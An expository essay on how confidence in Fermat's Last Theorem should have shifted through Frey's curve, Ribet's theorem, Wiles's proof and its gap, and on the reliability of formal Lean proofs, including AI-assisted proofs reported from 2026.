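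Each elliptic curve over the rationals has a conductor, a whole number whose prime factors are exactly the primes at which the curve degenerates. The curve above has conductor 11. The modularity conjecture is that every elliptic curve of conductor N has a modular form of level N whose coefficients equal the curve's shortfalls at all primes that do not divide N. This single form then gives the number of solutions modulo every such prime.

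### From a solution of Fermat's equation to a contradiction

Yves Hellegouarch attached elliptic curves to hypothetical solutions of Fermat's equation in his 1972 thesis. In a 1985 lecture at the Oberwolfach research institute in Germany, Frey argued that such a curve could not be modular. His proof was incomplete, and he expected specialists to finish it. The finished argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a^p + b^p = c^p, where p is a prime of at least 5 and a, b and c are nonzero integers with no common factor. By swapping the numbers and changing signs, one can arrange that b is even and a is one less than a multiple of 4.
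2. Write down the elliptic curve y^2 = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p). Its right-hand side is zero when x is 0, a^p or −b^p. The gaps between these three values are a^p, b^p and a^p + b^p, and the last of these equals c^p. One can write down such a curve for almost any a and b, but here the third gap is also a pth power, because a, b and c solve Fermat's equation.
3. The discriminant of a curve is a number that depends on the squares of these gaps, and for this one it is (abc)^(2p)/2^8. The conductor is much smaller. It is the product of the primes that divide abc, each taken once. Number theorists call a curve semistable when no prime divides its conductor twice, so this curve is semistable.
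4. If the modularity conjecture is true, some modular form has this conductor as its level and matches the curve.
5. Ribet's theorem now lowers the level. Suppose an odd prime l divides the level once, and the power of l in the discriminant is a multiple of p. Then there is another modular form, of level N/l, whose coefficients at almost all primes leave the same remainders on division by p. Every odd prime in the conductor of Frey's curve qualifies, so removing them one by one leads to a form of level 2.
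6. There are no modular forms of level 2. The curve is therefore not modular, and if all elliptic curves are modular, then a, b and c cannot exist.

Almost all the difficulty is in step 5. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, and for p^2 of them (with complex coordinates), adding p copies of the point gives zero. These p^2 points determine the curve's shortfalls up to multiples of p. If the exponent of l in the discriminant is a multiple of p, they behave as though the curve did not degenerate at l. In a letter of August 1985, Jean-Pierre Serre conjectured that a form without l in its level must then give rise to the same points. Mathematicians nicknamed this "conjecture epsilon" because they expected an easy proof, but Ribet did not prove it until July 1986.

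Step 5 also has a condition, without which the argument would wrongly show that some modular curves are not modular. Ribet mentions the curve y^2 + y = x^3 − x^2 − 10x − 20, which has conductor 11 and discriminant −11^5. This curve is modular, but lowering its level with p = 5 would lead to a form of level 1, which does not exist. Step 5 does not apply to it because its 25 special points contain a smaller set that the symmetries of algebra keep separate from the rest. Mazur had proved that this never happens for Frey's curves when p is at least 5.

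### Evidence for modularity before 1993

Ribet's theorem gave people reason to believe Fermat's only to the extent that they had reason to believe in modularity. Taniyama's 1955 version of the idea was partly wrong, and when Goro Shimura told Serre and André Weil in the early 1960s that every elliptic curve over the rationals should be modular, both were sceptical. Harris (2023) traces how they changed their minds in *Virtues of Priority*.

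In 1967 Weil published what people now call his converse theorem. The shortfalls of an elliptic curve define an infinite series in a complex variable s, and Hasse had conjectured that this series has a symmetry called a functional equation. Weil proved that if the series and a collection of its variants have the expected symmetries, the series must come from a modular form. Modularity therefore followed from a stronger form of Hasse's conjecture, and number theorists had already proved Hasse's conjecture in several cases. Even so, Weil wrote that it still seemed problematic whether every curve behaves this way, and he recommended the question to interested readers as an exercise.

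Weil also specified that the level of the form should equal the conductor of the curve, which made the conjecture easy to test. There are no forms of levels 1 to 10, so the conjecture implies that no elliptic curve over the rationals has a conductor in that range. A single exception would have refuted it. Weil explained this in a Paris café in the summer of 1966 to Serre, who was doubtful at first. Serre went home and checked the curves he knew. None had a conductor below 11, and none had conductor 16, another level without forms. "Within a few hours, I was convinced that the conjecture was true", he recalled in 2002, 36 years later.

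Larger tables followed in a volume published in 1975, for which Jacques Vélu and a colleague calculated all the relevant forms up to level 200. *Computing classical modular forms* (2020) recounts that the compilers matched these with curves that Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had found. *Tables of Elliptic Curves* gives the total as 749 curves, apart from errors. Such a match is hard to attribute to luck, because a form and its curve have to agree at every prime, and at a prime near 10,000 Hasse's bound allows about 400 different shortfalls.

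Shimura had proved that every suitable form with whole-number coefficients yields an elliptic curve, so starting from forms and finding their curves did not test the conjecture. A search tested it only by looking for curves independently, as Swinnerton-Dyer did, because it might then have found a curve without a form. The tables in *Algorithms for Modular Elliptic Curves* (Cremona 1992) reach level 1,000, but they start from the forms, so every curve in them is modular by construction. Armand Brumer and Oisín McGuinness listed 310,716 curves of prime conductor around 1990 but did not compare them with forms. Even the independent searches could show only that exceptions were not common. If one curve in a thousand were an exception, scattered at random, a table of 749 curves would probably contain none, because many of its curves are close relatives with identical shortfalls.

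Shimura proved the conjecture in 1971 for curves with complex multiplication, which have extra symmetries. For example, replacing x by −x and y by iy, where i^2 = −1, leaves y^2 = x^3 − x unchanged. Ribet calls the result suggestive and accepts it as evidence for the general conjecture. However, these curves are a biased sample, because their extra symmetries make them manageable. Semistable curves never have complex multiplication, so Shimura's theorem covered none of the curves in Frey's argument. Ribet also remarks that Wiles's methods produced the first infinite collection of modular curves that remain distinct even under changes of variable with complex coefficients, so by that standard only a finite list of cases had been proved before 1993.

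The best reason for belief was probably that the conjecture fitted with the rest of number theory. In the first half of the twentieth century, mathematicians had proved a similar but simpler correspondence for cases where the symmetries can be carried out in any order. From the late 1960s Robert Langlands extended it into a network of conjectures that included modularity, and mathematicians proved more and more of these in the opposite direction, from forms to objects like curves. Unlike the tables, this evidence did not depend on the conductor being small, which matters because a Frey curve would presumably have had an enormous one.

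Number theorists also had a motive for believing in modularity. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts how many rational solutions an elliptic curve has from the behavior of its series at a certain point. Without modularity, nobody could be sure the series made sense there. Harris describes modularity as something that number theorists collectively wanted. He also discusses a claim by the mathematician Serge Lang that Shimura changed the field's outlook by talking privately to a few leading people. If that is even roughly right, far fewer number theorists judged the question independently than shared the consensus of the 1980s.

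### What the link did to confidence in each conjecture

The point Gowers makes about broad claims being better tested than their consequences applies here. A false modularity conjecture could have come to light in many more ways than a false Fermat's Last Theorem. A curve of small conductor without a form would have been enough. So would a solution of certain other equations. Mazur notes that modularity also rules out nonzero solutions of

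A·X^N + Y^N = Z^N

for every prime N above 7 when A is a power of 3, 5 or 7, as long as N does not divide A. It does not rule them out for A = 2, which is just as well, since X = 1, Y = −1, Z = 1 is a solution for every odd N.

The size of the effect depends on what a person believed beforehand. In 1985, the number theorist mentioned earlier gave modularity a credence of 0.9 and Fermat's theorem 0.8. She saw no connection between them, so she would have treated them as independent.

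| | Fermat true | Fermat false |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity true | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Modularity false | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Ribet's theorem eliminates the 0.18, because modularity cannot be true if Fermat's theorem is false. The other three entries add up to 0.82, and dividing by this total gives her new credences:

Fermat: (0.72 + 0.08)/0.82 ≈ 0.976

modularity: 0.72/0.82 ≈ 0.878.

Credence in Fermat's theorem rises a great deal and credence in modularity falls a little, assuming that a proof of the link was about equally likely to be found in each of the three remaining cases. If m is the old credence in modularity and f the old credence in Fermat, proving the link multiplies the odds on Fermat by 1/(1 − m), raising them here from 4 to 40. It multiplies the odds on modularity by f, lowering them from 9 to 7.2.

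The link also gave people some reason to doubt modularity, though a weaker one than it gave them to believe Fermat's theorem. A conjecture found to have an unproved consequence has one more way of being false, so credence in it should fall unless the consequence was already certain. But the fall is small when the consequence was plausible to begin with. Someone with a strong argument against Fermat's theorem, whose credence in the theorem was only 0.2, would have had to lower their credence in modularity from 0.9 to 0.64 and raise their credence in Fermat's theorem to 0.71. Nobody had such an argument. The doubts about Fermat's theorem came from the missing proof and the bare possibility of hidden structure, whereas people had positive reasons to believe in modularity.

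The checked exponents could, in principle, have made up for the loss, because after 1986 every exponent that Kummer and Vandiver had settled counted as a confirmed consequence of modularity. Peter Sarnak, in a 2012 interview that Gowers cites, used the same kind of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, pointing out that people had proved many of its consequences without assuming it. In Fermat's case, this evidence adds almost no support for modularity, because under the random model, solutions at those exponents were already very unlikely whether or not modularity was true.

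Mathematicians' statements from the time broadly agree with the calculation. In *News Item for the Notices*, Ribet wrote in the summer of 1993 that his announcement had "convinced the mathematical community that Fermat's Last Theorem must be true", because everyone expected modularity to be proved one day. "Convinced" may be too strong, since he was describing the effect of his own result just after Wiles had announced a proof. Mazur's article is better evidence because he published it in 1991, before Wiles's announcement. It mentions "reams of evidence" for modularity but still calls Fermat's theorem a test. Neither Ribet nor Mazur mentions anyone who trusted modularity less because of the link.

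After 1986, anyone who still doubted Fermat's theorem also had to doubt modularity for semistable curves or suspect a mistake in Ribet's proof.

### The abc conjecture

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. *Questions about Number* (2023) calls it a distillation of recent work in the subject and of many ancient problems. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and a + b = c. Let R be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so R = 30, and c is unusually large compared with R. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than R. More precisely, for any exponent s greater than 1, only finitely many triples have c greater than R^s.

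A solution of Fermat's equation would be an extreme example. Put a = x^n, b = y^n and c = z^n. Raising a number to a power adds no new primes, so R is at most xyz, which is less than z^3. For n of at least 4 this means

c = z^n > R^(n/3) ≥ R^(4/3).

With s = 4/3, the conjecture allows only finitely many such triples. It therefore implies that Fermat's equation has only finitely many solutions without a common factor across all exponents above 3, and none beyond some exponent. Faltings had proved finiteness only for each exponent separately.

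The catch is that the conjecture does not tell anyone where the last exceptions are. Fermat's theorem would follow for all sufficiently large exponents, but nobody could say whether "sufficiently large" began at 10 or far beyond four million. A sharper version would do much better. If c were always less than R^2, then z^n would be less than z^6, so n would be at most 5, and mathematicians had settled exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825. The most extreme triple known by the early 1990s was

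2 + 3^10 × 109 = 23^5,

for which c is about R^1.63, comfortably within that limit.

Frey's curve also connects the abc conjecture to Fermat's theorem, but through a different property. Ribet explains that Serre's approach used the fact that the curve's discriminant is almost a perfect pth power, whereas the abc approach depends on the discriminant's size relative to the conductor. A flaw in one approach would not necessarily have affected the other.

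In 1993 the abc conjecture was only eight years old and had survived far fewer attempts to refute it than modularity had. One impressive piece of evidence for it was that Wilson Stothers and Richard Mason had independently proved the corresponding statement for polynomials in the early 1980s. That statement rules out polynomial solutions of Fermat's equation for every exponent above 2. The other main argument for abc was the random model, and someone who had already counted that model as evidence for Fermat's theorem should not have counted it again because it also supported abc.

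## Failed proofs, gaps and confidence in a proof

At the start of 1993, Fermat's Last Theorem had a long record of failed proofs. A doubter could argue that if the theorem were true, surely somebody would have proved it by then. The strength of this argument depends on who had tried and on how hard a true theorem of this kind can be to prove.

### Claimed proofs from Fermat to Miyaoka

Fermat himself made the first claim. He wrote that he had a marvelous proof, which the margin was too narrow to contain. He was probably mistaken. In the letters that survive he set exponents 3 and 4 to other mathematicians as challenges, but he never mentioned the general statement again, although he lived for nearly thirty more years. He could also be confidently wrong. He believed that every number of the form 2^(2^k) + 1 is prime, which is true for k = 0 to 4, but Euler found that

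2^32 + 1 = 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417.

Fermat's claim was still some evidence for the theorem, because he was more likely to make it if there was a proof for him to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had a 20% chance of fooling himself whether or not the theorem was true, and a 2% chance of finding a real proof if it was true. The likelihood ratio is then (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2)/0.2, or 1.08. For someone who trusted Fermat as Euler did, and put the chance of a real proof at 50%, the ratio would be 3.

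Lamé's 1847 proof failed at one identifiable step. On 1 March he told the Paris Academy that he could factor x^p + y^p using complex numbers and treat the factors like ordinary integers. Joseph Liouville objected at the same meeting that nobody had shown such numbers to have only one factorization into primes. In May he read out a letter from Kummer, who had already published a case where they have more than one. The error gave no reason to doubt the theorem, because the false statement was a general one about factorization. Kummer later factored x^p + y^p in the same way, worked around the false statement, and proved Fermat's claim for every regular prime.

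The false proofs submitted for the Wolfskehl Prize are much weaker evidence about whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true than their number suggests. Ribenboim prints a letter from Göttingen reporting 621 entries in the first year alone, and Landau had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. Hardly any of the entrants could have proved the theorem even if it was true, so they were about as likely to fail whether it was true or false, and more failures of this kind add almost no evidence.

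Yoichi Miyaoka's attempt in 1988 was far more serious. Miyaoka, an expert on the geometry of surfaces, had proved an important inequality between two numbers that describe a surface's shape. A suitable version for equations in whole numbers would have implied Fermat's theorem for all sufficiently large exponents. Early that year he announced such a version in Bonn, and newspapers reported it in March. Within weeks other specialists had found a gap that he could not close, and he withdrew the proof. The failure was a reason to think that the analogy between surfaces and equations in whole numbers was harder to use than Miyaoka had hoped. It had no bearing on the link to modularity that Ribet had established two years earlier.

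### What centuries without a proof suggest

People were bound to fail at both proving and refuting the theorem if it was false and every counterexample was too large to find, and almost bound to fail if it was true but very deep. The long failure therefore does little to show which of these was the case, but it does count against a third possibility, that the theorem was true and had a proof within reach.

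Someone in 1800 might give a probability of 0.5 to the theorem being true with an accessible proof, 0.3 to its being true with a very deep proof, and 0.2 to its being false with huge counterexamples. Suppose mathematicians had a 0.95 chance of finding an accessible proof by 1990 if one existed. If none has appeared by then, the 0.5 shrinks to 0.025, and credence in the theorem falls from 0.80 to 0.325/0.525, or about 0.62. For someone who had split the same 0.80 into 0.1 for an accessible proof and 0.7 for a deep one, it would fall only to 0.78. (All these numbers are invented too.) So the failure to find a proof should lower confidence much more for people who expected an easy one. If Corry is right that few good mathematicians worked on the theorem for long, 0.95 is too high and both falls should be smaller.

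There were reasons to expect a deep proof, or no proof at all. The number theorist Don Zagier has pointed out that the facts everyone expects can be the hardest to prove. When a statement is true only because there is no reason for it to be false, a prover has nothing to build a proof on. The normality of π, Gowers's main example, is a statement of this kind, and the random-model estimate made Fermat's theorem look like one too. Someone who believed the theorem because of that estimate should not have been surprised that it was hard to prove.

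Failed proofs are sometimes a sign that a statement is false. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that the eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who published proofs with subtle errors. Others proved the conjecture under various restrictions, and computations confirmed it in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100. In the summer of 2026 an AI model found a counterexample. On the face of it, this record looks much like that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which also had wrong proofs by good mathematicians, partial results and a long run of checked cases.

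One difference is that nobody had derived the Jacobian conjecture from a well-tested theory, as Ribet had in effect done for Fermat's Last Theorem. Another is that the random model gave a separate reason to expect Fermat's equation to have no solutions. Someone who looked only at the failed proofs could not have told the two conjectures apart.

### If the theorem had been unprovable

Some people took the long failure to prove the theorem as a sign that it was undecidable, meaning that the usual axioms could neither prove nor refute it. Ribenboim pointed out that it would then have to be true, because if it were false there would be a counterexample, and multiplying that out would refute the theorem.

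This does not work for every conjecture. If there were only finitely many twin primes, no single calculation would show it, because it would have to rule out any further pair. So if the twin prime conjecture were undecidable, it could be either true or false. Goldbach's conjecture is like Fermat's Last Theorem in this respect, because a computer can check any given even number by trying all the possible sums.

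One can also carry out this argument within Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A proof in Peano arithmetic that those axioms cannot refute Fermat's theorem would therefore give a proof of the theorem in Peano arithmetic. So anyone who showed that the theorem was undecidable in Peano arithmetic would have needed stronger axioms, and would have proved the theorem with them.

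There was little reason to expect Fermat's Last Theorem to be undecidable. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses Donald Knuth's suggestion that Goldbach's conjecture might be true but unprovable. Granville calls such claims hubris, because people's failure to understand something so far does not make it a permanent mystery. That seems right, and Fermat's theorem was eventually proved after centuries of failed attempts.

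### From June 1993 to 1995

Wiles announced his proof on 23 June 1993, at the end of the last of three lectures in Cambridge. Ribet had shown that Fermat's theorem would follow if all semistable elliptic curves were modular, and Wiles claimed to have proved that they are.

Wiles began with the points on a curve that each give zero when three copies are added together. For most curves, an earlier theorem connected these points to a modular form. He then considered every larger system of symmetries that extends this partial information and behaves as a semistable curve's system should. Some of these systems come from modular forms. If he could show that there are no more systems than modular forms to account for them, the curve's own system would have to come from a modular form too. The size of an object called a Selmer group limits the number of systems, so Wiles needed an upper bound on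 that size.

The gap was in that bound. Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, had gone through this part of the argument with Wiles before the announcement and seen nothing wrong. That summer, as one of the referees, he asked Wiles about a point he could not follow, and Wiles turned out to have no answer. Rumors spread during the autumn. On 3 December, Wiles posted a message to a Usenet newsgroup, *Fermat status* (Wiles, 1993), in which he wrote that the reviewers had raised a number of problems and that he had solved most of them. He said that the reduction to the Selmer group was correct, but that the calculation of the bound was "not yet complete as it stands". He believed that he would finish it in the near future with the ideas from his lectures.

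The repair took ten months and used partly different ideas. Wiles worked on it with his former student Richard Taylor from early 1994. In September he saw that an approach he had given up years before would work where the newer one had failed. He and Taylor allowed extra primes into the level of the modular forms, one carefully chosen set after another, and showed that the two counts continue to match as the level grows. This replaced the attempt to bound the Selmer group directly. Wiles sent the new argument to colleagues in October, and the two resulting papers appeared in 1995. He had correctly forecast in December 1993 that the repair would succeed, but he was wrong about the method and, on most readings of "near future", the date.

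During those months a person could hold three quite different credences. One was that the manuscript contained a complete proof, which after December was zero by its author's own account. Another was that somebody could complete it along roughly the same lines. The third was that Fermat's theorem was true. Let r be the credence that the strategy could be made to work, and t the credence the theorem would deserve if the strategy failed. Then

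Pr(theorem) = r + (1 − r) × t.

If t = 0.95, a value chosen only for illustration, then r = 0.9 after the lectures gives a credence in the theorem of 0.995. If the December message halves r to 0.45, that credence falls only to about 0.97. Even if all hope for the strategy had gone, it would have returned to 0.95, or slightly less, since the failure of such a strong attempt would be weak evidence against modularity. A gap shows that an argument does not establish its conclusion, but it does not provide a solution of Fermat's equation.

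An April Fools' message dated 1 April 1994 announced that Noam Elkies, who had refuted Euler's conjecture, had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem with an exponent above 10^20. The joke was cleverly designed, since the exponent was far beyond the range of all the computations and few people were better placed than Elkies to make such a discovery. Copies circulated without the date, and some mathematicians took the joke seriously for a day or two. For them, at least, the theorem was not yet beyond doubt.

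### How often accepted proofs are wrong

The repaired proof has now stood for three decades. How much confidence that should add depends on how often published proofs turn out to be wrong, and nobody knows the rate. Granville notes that mathematicians sometimes find significant errors in proofs that the community had accepted, and guesses that there are many more to find. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a book of errors by more than 300 mathematicians. Such collections do not give a rate, because errors are found only when somebody has a reason to read closely. Kummer's gaps at exponents 59 and 67 lasted more than sixty years, even though he was the leading authority on the problem. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years, from 1879 to 1890.

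Both of those theorems were true, which is common because authors usually try to prove statements that they already have other reasons to believe. The share of published proofs with an error is therefore larger, perhaps much larger, than the share of published theorems that are false. Granville describes accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong, and proofs whose plan was robust enough to survive the discovery of a mistake. Wiles's 1993 manuscript had a robust plan of this kind.

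Length also affects confidence in a proof. If each page of a 200-page proof has one chance in a thousand of containing a fatal error, independently of the others, the probability that the whole proof is sound is only 0.999^200, or about 0.82. Nobody today puts the chance of a fatal error in Wiles's proof anywhere near the remaining 18%, because specialists have read, taught and simplified it and used its method to prove other theorems, including the rest of the modularity conjecture. A fatal error would probably have caused trouble in that work. Granville quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he runs over it, then with the approval of his friends, and finally with that of the learned world. The rules of the Wolfskehl Prize allowed some time for this by requiring a wait of at least two years after publication, and Wiles received the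 money in 1997.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, lets a program check every step back to the axioms. Pelc (2014) notes in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* that a person would still have to trust the axioms, the rules of inference, the checking program, the hardware, and the honesty of whoever reports the result. If all of these can be trusted, Pelc argues, a successful check should raise confidence in the theorem, but not necessarily in the informal proof behind it, since a flawed argument might by accident lead to a correct formal one. But he considered this hypothetical. His argument, which later events have made outdated, was that for many theorems nobody knew whether a formal proof of manageable length existed, so a link to formal proofs could not add any confidence in them.

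The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has proceeded in stages. Best and colleagues formalized Kummer's theorem on regular primes. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a much larger project based on a modernized version of the proof by Wiles and Taylor. Its initial goal was to deduce the whole theorem from results known by the end of the 1980s, leaving those results to be formalized later. Even this exposed a mistake in a 1960s argument about an algebraic construction that a lot of later work relies on. Experts soon supplied another proof. AI has since made the background results much easier to formalize. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model to formalize a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, and the resulting 1.2 million lines of Lean included hard theorems from global class field theory, which the proof of Fermat's theorem also needs.

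The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the AI model Claude. It was a formal proof, about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the model's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable.

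A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. They followed four criteria that Buzzard had published the week before.

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
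2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the raw steps. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

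Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The check included a search of all the source files for hidden assumptions and showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted this version too.

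No referee could give this kind of assurance. On the day of Alpöge's release, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo also appeared, written by a human in ordinary mathematical prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. The page-by-page calculation above applies in full to a traditional manuscript of that length. The number of lines in a formal proof hardly affects whether it is correct, because the checkers are as reliable on the last line as on the first.

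*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is proving an upper bound on a certain sum over prime numbers, valid throughout arbitrarily late ranges. A zero with real part above 1/2 would make the sum break the bound, so the bound rules out such zeros, and the zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros with real part below 1/2. But Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account, a 265-page working draft of 22 November, does not prove the bound. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and takes what it needs from the Lean code. This is nearly the reverse of the situation in December 1993, when specialists followed Wiles's plan and knew that the proof was incomplete.

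Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton had objected to proofs of this kind two days before Alpöge's release. Since 1979 they have argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, calls them "industrial pollution", and groups its objections under specification, regress and utility. The utility objection, that unread proofs add little to what people understand, is serious, and the Riemann proof illustrates it, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. The regress objection is the old worry about who checks the checker. Several independent programs, two of them with proofs of their own soundness, do not end the regress, but they leave much less room for error than any human process,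 so specification is the objection that remains.

### Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they think it does. If someone leaves the word "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, Lean will accept 0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3 as a refutation.

One of the replies to Wiles's message of December 1993 contained a less trivial example. A regular poster who called himself Ludwig Plutonium announced that Fermat's theorem was false for every exponent, and gave two numbers,

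a = …8212890625 and b = …1787109376,

whose digits continue forever to the left. Each of them equals its own square, and therefore all its higher powers, and together they add up to 1. So a^n + b^n = 1^n for every n. The arithmetic is correct. But these are 10-adic numbers, a different system from the positive integers that Fermat's theorem is about.

The risk depends mostly on how many definitions a statement contains. Fermat's theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and anyone can read its formal version. The Riemann hypothesis needs more care because it uses the zeta function, which has no value at s = 1. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one at s = 1 and explicitly excludes that point from the hypothesis. Experts had looked for such problems long before anyone offered a proof.

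When a result is new, others have rarely vetted its statement. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard wrote that 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, but that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so the risk was mainly that readers would see the word "Lean" and not check what the code proved. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a milder mismatch in December. Six papers state that infinitely many spaces match the four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure, while the Lean proof covers only one, which is enough to disprove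 the smooth Poincaré conjecture.

The sharpest dispute was over Connes's rigidity conjecture. From any countable group one can build a von Neumann algebra, roughly a system of infinite matrices that records how the group's elements multiply. Different groups can produce the same algebra. For example, the group of remainders modulo 4 and the group of pairs of remainders modulo 2 both produce four separate copies of the complex numbers. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens among infinite groups that satisfy two conditions, known as ICC and property (T). On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a disproof with Lean code.

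In September theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of a paper in which Nielsen calls the disproof invalid. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code, reported two independent points of failure, and formalized both in Lean without errors. Nielsen concludes that the conjecture remains open.

Lean had accepted code from both sides. If each file had proved what its author intended, Lean's axioms would contradict each other. It is far more likely that one of the files proved something slightly different. Running Lean again could not show which one, because both files had already passed.

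A second counterexample did the most to settle the question. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed another pair of groups with the help of a different OpenAI model, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions rely on a standard fact also used in the small example above. When part of a group is commutative, the algebra retains that part only as a space of points that the rest of the group moves around, without the information about how its elements add. OpenAI changed the commutative part and kept the part that acts on it, so that one of the resulting groups has elements of order four and the other has none. Zhou kept both parts and changed how one acts on the other. An error specific to OpenAI's construction or its Lean code would therefore not affect Zhou's counterexample.

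The conjecture is false, and Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* records it as disproved by OpenAI's groups. Zhou used Lean only for selected parts of the argument. The rest is about twenty pages of ordinary proof, which a specialist can read without trusting any code.

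## How often widely believed conjectures turned out false

Mathematicians have refuted several well-known conjectures since 2019, including Connes's rigidity conjecture. These cases bear on Fermat's Last Theorem because we can judge whether a credence of 0.95 in it was well calibrated only by seeing how other confident beliefs turned out. Nobody kept a record of such credences for mathematics, so the evidence consists of individual cases, a few probabilities that people stated before they knew the answer, some polls, and one large batch of results from October 2026.

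The table lists some of the best-known cases. It is not a random sample, so its proportions can't be used to estimate how often widely believed conjectures turn out false.

| Conjecture | Proposed | Settled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedetniemi's, on coloring networks | 1966 | 2019 | false |
| Sensitivity, on functions of zeros and ones | 1992 | 2019 | true |
| Duffin–Schaeffer, on approximation by fractions | 1941 | 2019 | true |
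| Kaplansky's unit conjecture, on group algebra | 1940 | 2021 | false |
| Kahn–Kalai, on properties of random structures | 2006 | 2022 | true |
| Bunkbed, on random networks | c. 1985 | 2024 | false |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | false |
| Jacobian | 1939 | July 2026 | false in three or more dimensions |
| Connes's rigidity | c. 1980 | 2026 | false |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | true |

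### Refutations from 2019 to May 2026

Stephen Hedetniemi's conjecture is about the fewest colors needed to color the points of a network so that linked points have different colors. The product of two networks G and H has a point for each pair (g, h), with g from G and h from H. Two pairs are linked when their first members are linked in G and their second members are linked in H. Giving every pair the color of its first member colors the product correctly, and so does using the second member, so the product never needs more colors than whichever of G and H needs fewer. Hedetniemi conjectured that it always needs exactly that many.

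Mohamed El-Zahar and Norbert Sauer proved in 1985 that if both networks need at least four colors, so does their product. Xuding Zhu later proved a version for fractional colorings. But mathematicians also knew that the statement fails for some infinite networks and for networks with one-way links. Yaroslav Shitov refuted the original conjecture in a three-page paper in 2019. His networks had more points than the universe has atoms, and the smaller counterexamples others built later still have thousands. Checking small networks would therefore probably never have shown that the conjecture was false.

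Giles Gardam announced a counterexample to Kaplansky's unit conjecture in 2021. The conjecture concerns groups in which no element except the identity has a positive power equal to the identity. Finite sums of such a group's elements, with coefficients from a field, can be multiplied like polynomials. A single element with a nonzero coefficient always has an inverse, and the conjecture was that no other sum does. Most proofs of special cases used a property called unique products, which means that whenever two finite sets of group elements are multiplied together, some product arises in only one way. In 1988 David Promislow showed that a fairly simple group lacks this property. Gardam searched that group with a program for solving logical puzzles and found two sums of 21 terms each whose product is 1.

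The bunkbed conjecture seemed obvious but turned out to be false. It concerns two copies of a network, one above the other, with some points joined to their copies by vertical posts. Each horizontal link is deleted at random with the same probability. According to the conjecture, a point on the lower level is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on that level as to that point's copy above. Mathematicians had proved this for networks that link every pair of points, and in the limit where deletions are rare. In 2024 Lawrence Hollom refuted a version in which one link can connect more than two points. Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin then turned his example into an ordinary network of 7,222 points that disproves the original conjecture. The two probabilities in their network differ only after thousands of decimal places, which is too small a difference for any simulation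 to detect. Pak had argued in a 2020 blog post that mathematicians put too little effort into refuting conjectures.

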